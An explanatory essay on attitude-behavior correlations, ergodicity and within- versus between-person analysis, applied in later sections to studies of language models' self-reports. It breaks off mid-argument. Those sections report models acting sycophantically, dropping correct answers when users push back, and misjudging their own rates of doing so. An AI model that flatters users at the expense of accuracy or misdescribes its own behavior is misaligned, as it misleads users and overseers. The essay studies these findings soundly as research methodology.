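# Attitude-behavior correlations across people and consistency within a language model

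## What a correlation between attitudes and behavior measures

In social psychology, an attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad. People hold attitudes toward vaccines, political parties, their jobs and cheating in exams. In *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) distinguish attitudes from beliefs, which they define as judgments of how probable it is that a thing exists, has some quality or leads to some outcome. For example, the judgment that vaccines save lives is a belief, while being in favor of vaccines is an attitude. Psychologists have argued for most of a century about how closely attitudes and behavior are related, and in the last few years researchers have begun to ask the same question about language models, the systems that generate the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

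Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers use stated attitudes, meaning what a person or model, in answer to a question or questionnaire, says it values, prefers or would do. This definition is deliberately broad. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a handbook chapter by Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, treats a statement about what one would do as an intention, and separates attitudes toward things (the church) from attitudes toward acts (giving money to the church). These distinctions affect how large a correlation to expect, but the correlation is calculated the same way in every case.

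### The standard human study

To correlate attitudes with behavior, researchers record one attitude score, taken from a questionnaire, and one behavior score for each of many people. In a 1983 study described by Ajzen and colleagues, Manstead, Proffitt and Smart measured pregnant women's attitudes toward breastfeeding versus bottle feeding, then asked six weeks after the birth how each mother had been feeding her baby. The correlation was .67. In 1937, Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating, then let them mark their own tests, which gave them a chance to cheat. He found practically no correlation.

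In both studies each person supplies one pair of numbers, so the person is the unit of analysis, the thing that supplies one data point. The usual statistic is Pearson's correlation, r:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is person i's attitude score, yᵢ is that person's behavior score, and x̄ and ȳ are the group's averages. The formula uses only each score's distance from the group's average. A person who is above average on both scores, or below average on both, adds a positive product to the numerator, while a person who is above average on one and below on the other adds a negative product. The denominator adjusts for how widely the scores spread, which keeps r between −1 and 1. The result is a between-person correlation, which measures whether people with higher attitude scores than others also show more of the behavior than others.

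In a 1969 review of early studies, Wicker wrote that correlations between attitudes and behavior are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero", and he more or less called for abandoning the idea of attitudes. The usual benchmark today is Kraus (1995), *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, which pooled 88 studies with 22,106 participants and concluded that attitudes substantially predict future behavior. Weighting each study equally, Kraus found a mean correlation of r = .38. (Ajzen and colleagues give this value in their table but .36 in their text.) Other syntheses report similar averages. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) used 797 studies and put the mean at .41 for behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure. Results vary widely around all these averages, and Kraus traced some of the variation to moderators, variables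 on which the strength of the relation depends, such as how certain people are of their attitude.

A correlation of .38 means that if a person's attitude is one standard deviation more favorable than average, the best straight-line prediction is that their behavior is .38 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the mean. If both scores follow the normal bell curve, then of two people chosen at random, the one with the more favorable attitude also shows more of the behavior about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

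That connection is real but loose. The correlation exceeds both thresholds for a medium-sized effect that Granados Samayoa and Albarracín cite (.3 from Cohen and .2 from Funder and Ozer), and it is about twice the average of .17 that they report for beliefs and behavior. A correlation of about .40 is also the upper limit that skeptics about personality once set on predicting behavior from traits. W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up* describes that limit as more impressive than people sometimes recognize.

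We cannot tell from a correlation of .38 whether anyone kept their word. It does not mean that 38 percent of people act on their attitudes, or that people do 38 percent of what they say. Two invented groups illustrate this.

### Two invented groups

Suppose researchers ask five people how many of their neighbors' next ten requests for help they would agree to, and then count how many they do agree to.

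| Person | Says | Does | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Eva | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 6 for the words and 3 for the deeds. The differences from the average are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the words, and 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for the deeds. The products of the paired differences add up to 20, and their squares add up to 40 for the words and 10 for the deeds. The square root of 40 × 10 is 20, so r = 20/20 = 1. The correlation is perfect even though none of the five people did what they said they would.

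Now five other people:

| Person | Says | Does | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Femi | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Greta | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hugo | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ines | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Jonas | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Everyone does exactly as much as they said. Every distance from the average is zero, so r = 0/0, which is undefined. (This is different from a correlation of zero. There is simply no correlation to compute, because nobody differs from anybody.)

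The most famous study in the field comes close to this undefined case, from the opposite side. LaPiere traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common, and recorded whether restaurants and hotels served them. Virtually all did. He then wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all the replies were negative. Psychologists have cited this ever since as proof that attitudes and behavior come apart, and on the plain reading it is: nearly everyone said no and did yes. But with both columns almost constant there is next to nothing to correlate. Perfect honesty and nearly universal contradiction leave r in the same condition. (There is also some doubt about what the unit was. Dillehay objected in 1973 that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person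 who had served the couple.)

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when one of its variables hardly varies in the sample. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of very young children, few if any of whom intend to use illicit drugs. Even if the children answer sincerely, their intentions cannot predict which of them will use drugs later.

### Three senses of consistency

"Consistent" can therefore mean at least three things, and a single number rarely covers more than one of them.

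The between-person correlation measures how closely people's rank order on one measure matches their rank order on the other, and in Ana's group the match is perfect. Pearson's r also depends on whether the spacing between scores matches, while Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. This kind of consistency belongs to the group. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* gives an index of how much each person adds to it. People who hold about the same rank on both measures add a lot, people whose ranks differ widely add little or subtract, and the average over everyone equals Spearman's correlation. A person's share still depends on who else is in the sample, so Ana's could change in a different group even if what she says and does stays the same.

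Absolute match between word and deed is what most people have in mind when they call somebody consistent. The average gap measures it: 3 requests in Ana's group, 0 in Greta's. It needs no variation between people and works for a sample of one. What it does need is a common scale, and here most human studies fall short. Researchers typically measure an attitude by having people rate how good or bad an act is, and behavior by how often they perform it, as Ajzen and colleagues point out. There is no gap to compute between "very good" and "twice a week". I suspect this is a good part of why

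 the field settled on correlations, which can relate any two scales to each other.

Researchers who study animal behavior use separate terms for rank order and absolute match. *Inter-individual differences in laboratory rats as revealed by three behavioural tasks* distinguishes agreement repeatability, which concerns absolute scores, from consistency repeatability, which concerns an animal's rank relative to the others. If every rat grows calmer as it gets used to the apparatus, agreement repeatability falls, but consistency repeatability doesn't have to.

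Something similar may happen between what people say and what they do. Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that LaPiere's hosts were not really inconsistent, because refusing a couple at the door is harder than refusing them by letter, and moderately prejudiced people do only the easier of the two. If he is right, the gap reflects how hard each act is, and people's ranking from most to least prejudiced can stay the same across both acts, as the ranking in Ana's group does. Ajzen and colleagues consider the idea elegant but unproven. In one experiment, people who agreed to a hypothetical donation and then declined to make the real one held attitudes no less favorable than those of people who donated. Campbell's account predicts that their attitudes would be more moderate.

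The remaining sense is profile agreement within one unit. If all the numbers in Ana's table belonged to Ana, and the five rows were five kinds of request (lifts, babysitting and so on, ten of each), the correlation would still be 1 because the arithmetic is the same. But it would now be a within-person correlation, which measures whether one person's behavior rises and falls with that person's own attitude, across occasions or across attitude objects.

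Psychologists also use the word "ipsative" for measurements of this kind, which have meaning only relative to the person. *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022) gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one would love all three and the other would dread them all. The indices of Cronbach and Gleser, which *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* applies to adolescents, split a profile into elevation (its average level), scatter (how much the scores vary) and shape (which scores are high and which are low). A correlation measures only shape. For Ana's relabeled table, the squared differences between words and deeds add up to 55. Subtracting each column's average first removes elevation and reduces the sum to 10. Standardizing the columns as well removes scatter and reduces it to 0.

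A matching total does not guarantee matching responses to individual requests, either. Greta said she would agree to eight requests out of ten, and she did. But suppose she had meant to refuse the two requests for money, and the two she actually refused were for help on a Saturday morning. Her total is still right, but if yes is scored as 1 and no as 0, her stated and actual responses correlate at −.25 across the ten requests.

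### What can vary when the subject is a language model

In studies of people, the choice of unit seems obvious because individuals are already separate and a study needs many of them. A researcher who studies one language model has only one subject, and can compute a correlation only if something else varies. There are five main candidates for this unit.

| What varies | One data point | What a high correlation would mean |
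|---|---|---|
| Run | One answer sampled from the model to a given prompt; repeated runs differ by chance | Runs with a stronger statement also come with more of the behavior |
| Wording | One phrasing of the question, or one order of the answer options | Phrasings that draw a stronger statement also draw more of the behavior |
| Situation | One condition, meaning a situation or item type in which researchers measure the model's rate of a behavior | The model does more of it where it says it would do more |
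| Persona | One character that a prompt tells the model to adopt | Characters that claim more also do more |
| Model | One model among several | Models that claim more of a trait than others also show more of it |

In *Stick to your role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a questionnaire about personal values after short conversations on five topics, such as chess or a joke. They shuffled the order of the answers, and in part of the work they had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien or 50 real people. They computed two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and ipsative stability is whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had a rank-order stability of .43 across the Tolkien characters and an ipsative stability of .84 with no character to play. The set-ups differ,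 and both figures compare statements with other statements rather than with behavior, but the two figures, quoted separately, would give very different pictures of how stable the model is.

Undefined correlations like Greta's also occur in practice. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that its own rate would be 0% for every subject. The actual rate varied by subject, so the prediction was wrong, and because it was constant, its correlation with the behavior was undefined. Blandfort and Pawar score such cases as zero when they average over models and tests. This is reasonable for ranking methods of prediction, but a zero can then mean either that the forecasts were unrelated to the behavior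 or that they were all the same. They also report the average error and its direction, which separates absolute match from rank order. The models' direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measures the correlation across models instead. Contreras gave each of the 25 models 300 questionnaire items 30 times, and weighted the 750 runs so that each model counted as one participant. He then correlated the models' self-descriptions with human ratings of what they wrote.

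Kraus's mean correlation of .38 describes differences between people. Blandfort and Pawar find a correlation of .04 for direct self-report, averaged over twelve model entries and nine tests, but it describes differences between situations that one model meets. Contreras's .09, averaged over five traits, describes differences between models. These figures don't by themselves show that models are less consistent than people, because comparing them with Kraus's requires first deciding which of the five kinds of variation, if any, takes the place of people. Some researchers do hold models to a human standard. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports how often the links between a model's self-reported traits and its behavior agree with the pattern expected from people, and for most tasks the share is between 45 and 57 percent, close to chance.

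## Why a relation across people need not hold within one person

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But if any one of them tries to type faster than usual, they will make more mistakes. Ellen Hamaker, a methodologist, uses this example to explain how two things can be related one way across people and the opposite way within each person. In *Individuals are not small groups, II*, Kurz (2019) simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. The correlation between speed and mistakes across typists was −.70 on the first occasion, while the correlations within individual typists clustered around +.3.

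The same could happen with attitudes and behavior. Suppose people with more favorable attitudes toward exercise also exercise more. We still wouldn't know whether one of them, Ana, exercises more in the weeks when she favors it more than usual. She might go to the gym every Tuesday however she feels about it. Or she might favor exercise most just after a week without any, in which case her own correlation could be negative. Psychologists use the term "ecological fallacy" for drawing a conclusion about one person from a correlation across people.

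### Splitting one correlation into two

The word "ecological" comes from sociology, where an ecological correlation is one across groups of people, usually the populations of different areas. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson warned sociologists against using such correlations to draw conclusions about individuals. In one of his examples, from the 1930 US census, about 10% of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country, which is a correlation of +.118 across individuals. But across the nine census divisions, the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people correlated at −.619, so divisions with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

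Robinson also gave an equation that connects the two levels. His levels were areas and persons, but the same algebra works one step down, with persons in place of areas and occasions in place of persons. (He left out the derivation for lack of space and offered a copy to any reader who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope.)

Let xᵢⱼ be the attitude of person i on occasion j, x̄ᵢ that person's own average, and x̄ the average of everybody. Each score's distance from the overall average then has two parts:

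xᵢⱼ − x̄ = (x̄ᵢ − x̄) + (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)

The first bracket is how far the person's usual attitude lies from the group's average. The second is how far their attitude on this occasion lies from their usual one. Behavior, y, splits the same way.

The numerator of a correlation comes from multiplying each x distance by the matching y distance. With two parts on each side there are four products. Two of them multiply a person's usual level on one variable by a momentary deviation on the other, and these disappear when we add up the occasions, because the usual level is constant and a person's deviations from their own average sum to zero. What remains is the covariance of people's usual levels plus the covariance of their momentary deviations. (A covariance is the average product of the paired distances, before the division that turns it into a correlation.)

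Now let h²ₓ be the share of the variance in attitude that lies between people, and h²ᵧ the same share for behavior. Each covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so dividing everything by the overall standard deviations of x and y gives:

r_total = hₓ hᵧ r_between + √(1 − h²ₓ) √(1 − h²ᵧ) r_within

Here r_between is the correlation between people's usual attitudes and their usual behavior, and r_within is the correlation between momentary deviations from these usual levels, pooled across people.

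Suppose 60% of the variance in attitude and 50% of the variance in behavior lies between people, r_between is .6, and r_within is −.1. The between-person term is √.6 × √.5 × .6, or about .33. The within-person term is √.4 × √.5 × −.1, or about −.04. The overall correlation is their sum, about .28.

A survey that measures each person once estimates this total. A person's answer is their usual attitude plus whatever was different that day, and a single answer can't separate the two. So the researcher in this example would report a correlation of about .28, which is less than half the between-person value of .6 and has the opposite sign from the within-person value. Kraus's mean of .38 comes from studies with one attitude score per person, so it also mixes between-person and within-person relations.

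The mixture also depends on how researchers collect the data, even when the people and their attitudes are the same. If they average each person's attitude and behavior over 20 separate occasions, most of the momentary deviations cancel out, and the correlation in the example rises to about .57. If they measure attitude once and behavior once several weeks later, the day's deviation in attitude may have faded and no longer be related to the behavior. If so, the second term is zero and the correlation is .33.

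We can't work out r_between and r_within from the total correlation, either. With the same variance shares, a total of .28 could come from an r_between of .52 and an r_within of zero, in which case people's behavior doesn't follow changes in their attitude at all. It could also come from an r_between of zero and an r_within of .63, in which case each person's behavior follows changes in their own attitude quite closely, but people who are usually more favorable do no more than anyone else.

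The two terms can cancel. In *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) work through a version of the typing example in which speed and accuracy correlate at +.5 between people and −.5 within each person, with equal variance at both levels, so the total correlation is zero. A researcher who tested everybody once would conclude that speed and accuracy are unrelated, even though they are related at both levels. Von Oertzen and colleagues expect reversals of this kind where two kinds of performance draw on the same limited resource. People with more of the resource can do better at both, so the correlation across people is positive. But each person has to divide their own supply between the two, so the correlation within a person is negative. They suggest that the number and the quality of a scientist's publications may be related in the same way.

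### Ergodicity

Studying a thousand people once gives the same averages, variances and correlations as studying one person a thousand times only if the process is ergodic, meaning that variation across individuals has the same statistical structure as variation within an individual over time. The concept comes from thermodynamics. Peter Molenaar brought it into psychology in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" refers to research that studies individuals one at a time. Lundh's *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (2023) quotes Molenaar as writing that results carry over from variation between people to variation within a person "only under very strict conditions – which are hardly obtained in real psychological processes".

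The first condition, homogeneity, is that everyone in the population has the same statistical properties, including the same average over time. The second, stationarity, is that these properties don't change over time.

*Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives examples of what breaks each condition. Homogeneity fails if people respond differently to the same thing. Some schoolchildren put in more effort once they feel in control of a task, while others relax and put in less, so no single correlation between control and effort describes them all. Homogeneity can also fail when everyone responds in the same way but people differ in their averages. If each person's anxiety falls by the same amount after a drink, but people who are more anxious in general also drink more, then the correlation between drinking and anxiety is negative within every person and positive across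 people on any given evening.

Learning breaks stationarity because it changes how a person responds over time. Someone new to calculus may find it frustrating at first and much less so a month later, so their average frustration over the month describes neither the start nor the end well. Stationarity also depends on the time scale, since a process that looks steady over a week may drift over a year.

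The condition that everyone has the same long-run average attitude rules out the lasting differences between people that most attitude researchers set out to study. If the condition held, h²ₓ and h²ᵧ would both be zero, the first term of the formula would vanish, and a survey would estimate r_within directly. If some people are consistently more religious than others over the years, for example, religious attitudes are not strictly ergodic. It is therefore often more useful to ask only whether the correlations at the two levels are similar, which can be true even if people's averages differ.

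Psychologists seldom check whether a relation across people also holds within one person. Speelman, Parker and colleagues reviewed a year of articles in three major journals and concluded that most researchers assume it does (*Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*).

### How far apart the levels are in practice

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018), the best-known attempt to measure the difference, reanalyzed six existing data sets. In the first, 78 people, about half of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their mood and behavior four times a day for 30 days. If the data are arranged in a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion, a correlation down one column describes one person over time, and a correlation along one row describes everybody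 at one moment, as an ordinary survey would. Fisher and colleagues calculated 78 correlations of each kind and averaged them.

| Pair of ratings | Average within a person | Average across people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 | .75 |
| Depressed mood and worry | .40 | .71 |
| Fear and avoidance of activities | .23 | .46 |

The correlations across people have the same signs as those within one person, but are one and a half to two times as large. Each row of the grid is itself a one-occasion survey, so the .75 correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure is already the kind of mixture the formula describes. The correlation between people's usual levels of the two should be higher still.

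Measurement error could explain part of the difference. Random error, such as a careless answer, mostly cancels out when a person's answers are averaged, but it remains in the deviations from that average and weakens the within-person correlation. The lower within-person figures therefore don't prove that mood and worry are less closely connected within a person than between people.

The strength of the correlation also varies from person to person, which the averages don't show. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the individual correlations had a standard deviation of .23. Some of that is chance, but probably not much. After Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one rating to the next, the average correlation was .41 and the standard deviation .22. If everyone had the same true correlation of .41, estimates from about 130 ratings per person would have a standard deviation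 of only about .07. For fear and avoidance, Lundh notes that some people showed no correlation, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

Fisher and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison. The spread of the correlations was two to four times larger among individuals than among the cross-sections (.23 against .07 for depressed mood and loss of pleasure). They take this to mean that researchers overestimate how accurately group results describe individuals. I find this less convincing than the other results. Every cross-section contains the same 78 people, so the cross-sections were bound to resemble each other, even if those people had been far more varied.

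Reversals also occur outside the typing example. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, scanned the brains of more than 4,000 young people during a task that required pressing a button quickly unless a stop signal appeared. In parts of the brain, the relation between activity and reaction time had one sign when they compared people's averages and the opposite sign when they followed each person from trial to trial. However, the two analyses used slightly different measures of brain activity, so the difference between comparing people and following each person may not be the only reason the sign changed.

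### Attitudes across occasions and across objects

None of these results concerns attitudes. To test whether a person's behavior follows their attitudes, researchers can track one attitude across occasions, such as how the person feels about exercise each day for a month, or compare the person's attitudes toward several objects, such as four parties in the same election. Both kinds of study yield within-person correlations, and the formula applies to both, with objects taking the place of occasions in the second. But the two correlations measure different things. Someone whose attitudes never change has no correlation across occasions, for the same reason that Greta's group had none in the earlier example, but can still vote for the party they like best.

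Researchers can use people's attitudes to predict their choice of contraception in two ways. A prediction across subjects is that the people who like a given method more than others do will be the ones who use it. A prediction within subjects is that each person will use the method they like best. Contraception is a convenient subject for the second design because people can have an opinion of every method but generally use only one or two. The prediction within subjects may succeed even when the one across subjects fails.

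Two invented people, who rate each method from 1 to 7, illustrate how this can happen.

| Person | Pill | Condom | Diaphragm | IUD | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Pill |
| Lucy | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Condom |

Both use their favorite method, so the within-subjects prediction is right twice. But Kate likes condoms more than Lucy does, and it is Lucy who uses them. A researcher who looked only at condoms would find that the less favorable person was the user. Lucy may dislike contraception in general, or she may just give low ratings to everything. Either way, her choice depends on how the methods compare with each other in her eyes, and a correlation across people for a single method leaves that out. (Researchers can put the same kind of question to a language model by asking it about several options.)

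One limitation of this design is that a person's behavior scores are not independent of one another. The four methods are a short, fixed list, and somebody who uses one has less reason to use the others. Accurate prediction across objects also doesn't show whether a person's behavior would change if their attitude did. If a doctor talked Lucy into a better opinion of the pill, she might switch to it, or she might carry on as before out of habit.

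Studies across occasions are better suited to that problem, and most of them come from health psychology, where researchers measure intentions more often than attitudes. In *Beyond the cross‐section*, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for defining the gap between intention and behavior as occurring within a person but studying it across people. Some studies report the share of variance in behavior that intentions explain, which is about 23 to 28% for physical activity. Others count the people who intended to act and didn't, which was 46% of those who intended to be physically active.

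Jekauc and colleagues object to both methods, but the objection applies to them differently. The explained variance is the square of a correlation across people, so it has all the difficulties described above. The 46% is the share of people whose behavior fell short of their own intention, so it does concern the match between intention and behavior. But each person appears only once, so it could mean that 46% of people never do what they intend or that everybody fails 46% of the time. Helping people would take very different measures in the two cases.

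As an alternative, Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and recording whether they go. They cite several studies that already track people closely. Conroy and colleagues found that about half of the variance in intentions to be physically active, and more than three quarters of the variance in daily activity, came from changes within each person over time. In a study by Knapova and colleagues, the within-person shares were 71% for daily intentions and 60% for step counts.

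Putting these shares into the formula gives r_between a weight of about .35 and r_within about .61 with Conroy's figures. With Knapova's, the weights are .34 and .65. So if researchers asked a large group of people one morning what they intended to do that day, and recorded what they did, the correlation would mostly reflect the relation within people, even though it was computed across them. Typical surveys ask about intentions for the coming weeks or months. These probably vary less from day to day, so r_between should get more weight.

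Jekauc and colleagues cite other studies that bear on the two conditions of ergodicity. Maher and colleagues found that intentions and behavior are more closely connected on weekday mornings and evenings than at weekends, which violates stationarity. Pickering and colleagues found that some people's intentions fluctuate more than others', and that these people were more active, which violates homogeneity. Kahveci and colleagues followed people who were trying to smoke less and found that daily changes in intention and craving were closely linked to how much they smoked that day.

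These studies show that people's intentions change a great deal and that these changes are related to behavior. They don't show that the relation within people is weaker than the relation across people, or that it has the opposite sign. A large share of variance within people only gives r_within a large weight in the overall correlation, whatever its value. The reversal that Jekauc and colleagues report comes from Wong and Gong's data on more than 7,000 adults and concerns health rather than intentions. People who felt healthier than others were more active, but people tended to become more active after their own health declined, especially if they were older.

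### When the levels agree

The two levels don't always disagree. Taller people are usually heavier, and a child who grows taller also gets heavier, as von Oertzen and colleagues point out. In Fisher and colleagues' second sample, heart rate and a measure of how it varies with breathing correlated at −.35 within people and −.39 across them. (The within-person figure fell to −.18 once they removed the carry-over from one measurement to the next, so the agreement depends partly on the analysis.)

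Adolf and Fried's reply to Fisher and colleagues, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, argues that results can carry over from groups to individuals even where strict ergodicity fails. They describe a continuum on which group and individual results may match once researchers control for whatever makes people differ or change. In the typing example, the obvious thing to control for is skill. Among equally skilled typists, the faster ones on a given day are probably just hurrying, so they should make more mistakes, as each typist does when typing faster. How useful this is depends on whether researchers know what to control for and how many factors there are.

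A full reversal seems less likely to me for attitudes than for typing, because liking exercise and doing it don't compete for a limited resource the way speed and accuracy do. I would be less surprised by a correlation within people that is positive but weaker, or one that varies a lot from person to person. But compensation could still produce negative correlations in some people, for example if they resolve to exercise more after a lazy week.

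To find out whether the relation holds within people for a particular attitude, researchers need to measure both the attitude and the behavior many times in each of many people. They can then compare the correlation between people's average attitude and average behavior with the correlation between their deviations from those averages. They should also check whether the correlation differs between individuals by more than chance, and whether the first half of the study gives the same result as the second. With 30 days of diary entries and a true correlation of zero, one person's estimated correlation will typically be off by almost .2, so a month is enough to estimate the average person's correlation but too short to estimate Ana's precisely.

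Experiments are another way to learn about individuals from a group. Adolf and Fried give the example of a drug trial, where random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them estimates the drug's effect within the average person. Suppose researchers gave a randomly chosen half of a group a persuasive message about exercise, and that half became more favorable and then exercised more. This would be evidence that the message changed what people did. The researchers would still need to rule out that it worked other than by changing attitudes, such as by reminding people to exercise. The average effect could also come from a large change in a few people. Jekauc and colleagues recommend trials that randomize the same people many times, which can also show when a prompt works.

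No study can prove ergodicity in the strict sense. Statistical tests can detect violations, but they can also miss them. von Oertzen and colleagues trace the problem to the definition, which requires every person to have the same distribution of possible scores at every moment. To check that directly, a researcher would have to observe the same person at the same moment many times, which is impossible. Researchers do something very close to it with language models whenever they send a model the same prompt more than once.

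## Correlating repeated runs and reworded prompts of one model

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. For each piece, it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and a random draw picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draws depart from the most likely continuation. The draws can differ when a researcher sends the same prompt twice, so a model that rates its own agreeableness at 4 in one run may give a 5 in the next. Only the draws differ between runs, because the model has no memory of the first conversation and has learned nothing from it.

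The nearest human counterpart to variation between repeated runs of one model is measurement error. Textbooks define a person's true score on a test as the average they would get if they took it many times, with their memory of it wiped after each attempt. Error is the difference between a single result and that average. This procedure is impossible with a person, but a short script can carry it out on a model.

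Unlike the variation between repeated runs, the effect of rewording a prompt recurs. If a model rates itself higher when the answer options run from 5 down to 1, it will tend to do so in later runs too, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove the difference. Researchers vary the phrasing, the format, the order of the options, and the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, collects examples of how much this can matter. Some models' moral judgments changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)", and some models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

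The nearest human counterpart to a repeated run or a reworded prompt is another occasion, when the same person answers on a different day, in a different room, or on a different version of the form. The match isn't close, since few people would change a moral judgment because of a label. A new wording can also be hard to distinguish from a new situation. In another of Lin's examples, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. This changes only one word, but it also changes what a character in the story can see.

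Reworded prompts and repeated runs differ in whether they can make questionnaire and task scores vary together. The same system prompt can precede both the questionnaire and the task and push both scores up or down, whereas the random sampling in one conversation doesn't affect the sampling in another.

### Runs are not participants

Analyzing a thousand runs of one model as if they were data from a thousand people is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as measurements of independent units. The two datasets look the same in a spreadsheet, with a thousand rows each. Lin lists pseudoreplication as a common failure in research on language models.

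The design effect measures how much this matters. Suppose a cluster contains m measurements, each with variance σ², and any two of them correlate at ρ. This ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The variance of the cluster's mean adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

Var(mean) = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent measurements, each with variance σ², would have variance σ²/m. If every pair of measurements has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

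*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) calculates an effective sample size for an audit of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Keough sent 350 prompts to eight variants of Google's Gemini under three sets of system instructions, which makes 8,400 combinations. Some were repeated, for a total of 8,830 responses. The main judge, which scored the responses from 1 to 5, was one of the eight variants. Nearly every variant was sycophantic on some prompts and hardly any were on others, so responses to the same prompt resembled each other, with an intraclass correlation of .171. With about 25.2 responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 24.2 × .171, or about 5.15, and the effective sample size is about 1,716.

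Keough's confidence intervals treat all 8,830 responses as independent, so they are too narrow by a factor of √5.15, or about 2.3, as he acknowledges. The differences between generations of Gemini, his main comparison, remain clear in a test that treats each prompt as one unit. Collecting more responses per prompt would have helped very little, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 350/.171, or about 2,047.

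The clusters in this calculation are prompts, so the 1,716 concerns how precisely the audit measures sycophancy on prompts like these. A claim about models in general would rest on eight variants from one company. And in a study of a single model, the model is the only cluster. Extra runs then give a more precise estimate of that model's average, which is often worth having, but the number of participants stays at one. (This is why Contreras weighted his runs by model.)

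### Regressing tasks on traits, one model at a time

*The Personality Illusion* is the best-known study to compare models' self-reports with their behavior. Its main analysis covers 12 instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow instructions), ranging from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered one questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself to reach a goal.

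The researchers then adapted tasks from psychology to get five measures of behavior. To measure risk-taking, they had the model choose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would lose it points and end the game. To measure stereotyping, they had it sort words such as "peace" and "hostile" between two social groups. To measure sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma again from a user who favored the opposite answer. The other two measures, both of honesty, were whether the model's confidence in its answers to factual questions matched its accuracy and whether it gave the same confidence when asked again.

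The researchers took 27 outputs per condition, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The system prompts were a blank one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". For each model and task, they fitted a regression that predicted the behavior from the self-reported traits, and checked whether each coefficient had the sign that research on people suggests. For example, extraverted people take more risks on average, and people with more self-regulation take fewer.

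About 24% of the associations were statistically significant (roughly 84 of 350 coefficients, calculated from the percentages in the appendix). Of those, 52% (about 44) had the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The largest Qwen model did better than the rest, with 82% of all its coefficients in the human direction, and was the only model whose result was distinguishable from chance.

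The paper also reports coefficients for all 12 models together, for small and large models, and for the Llama and Qwen families. These pooled coefficients mix differences between runs with differences between models, and their sign can depend on how the models are grouped. For agreeableness and sycophancy, the coefficient is −10.46 among the small models and +6.61 among the large ones, both significant, and +0.91 for all models together.

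The researchers conclude that what models say about themselves is dissociated from how they behave, and that even the best models fail to act in line with the traits they report.

### What to expect from a model with stable traits

Whether the per-model regressions support that conclusion depends on how the researchers matched questionnaire runs to task runs. The statistical appendix describes the checks and the confidence intervals but gives no matching rule. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by largely the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), describes the rule. The questionnaire and the tasks ran in independent sessions, "linked only by matched sampling parameters", such as the same temperature and system prompt. The team calls this the hardest test of coherence, but I don't think it tests coherence at all for runs that differ only by chance.

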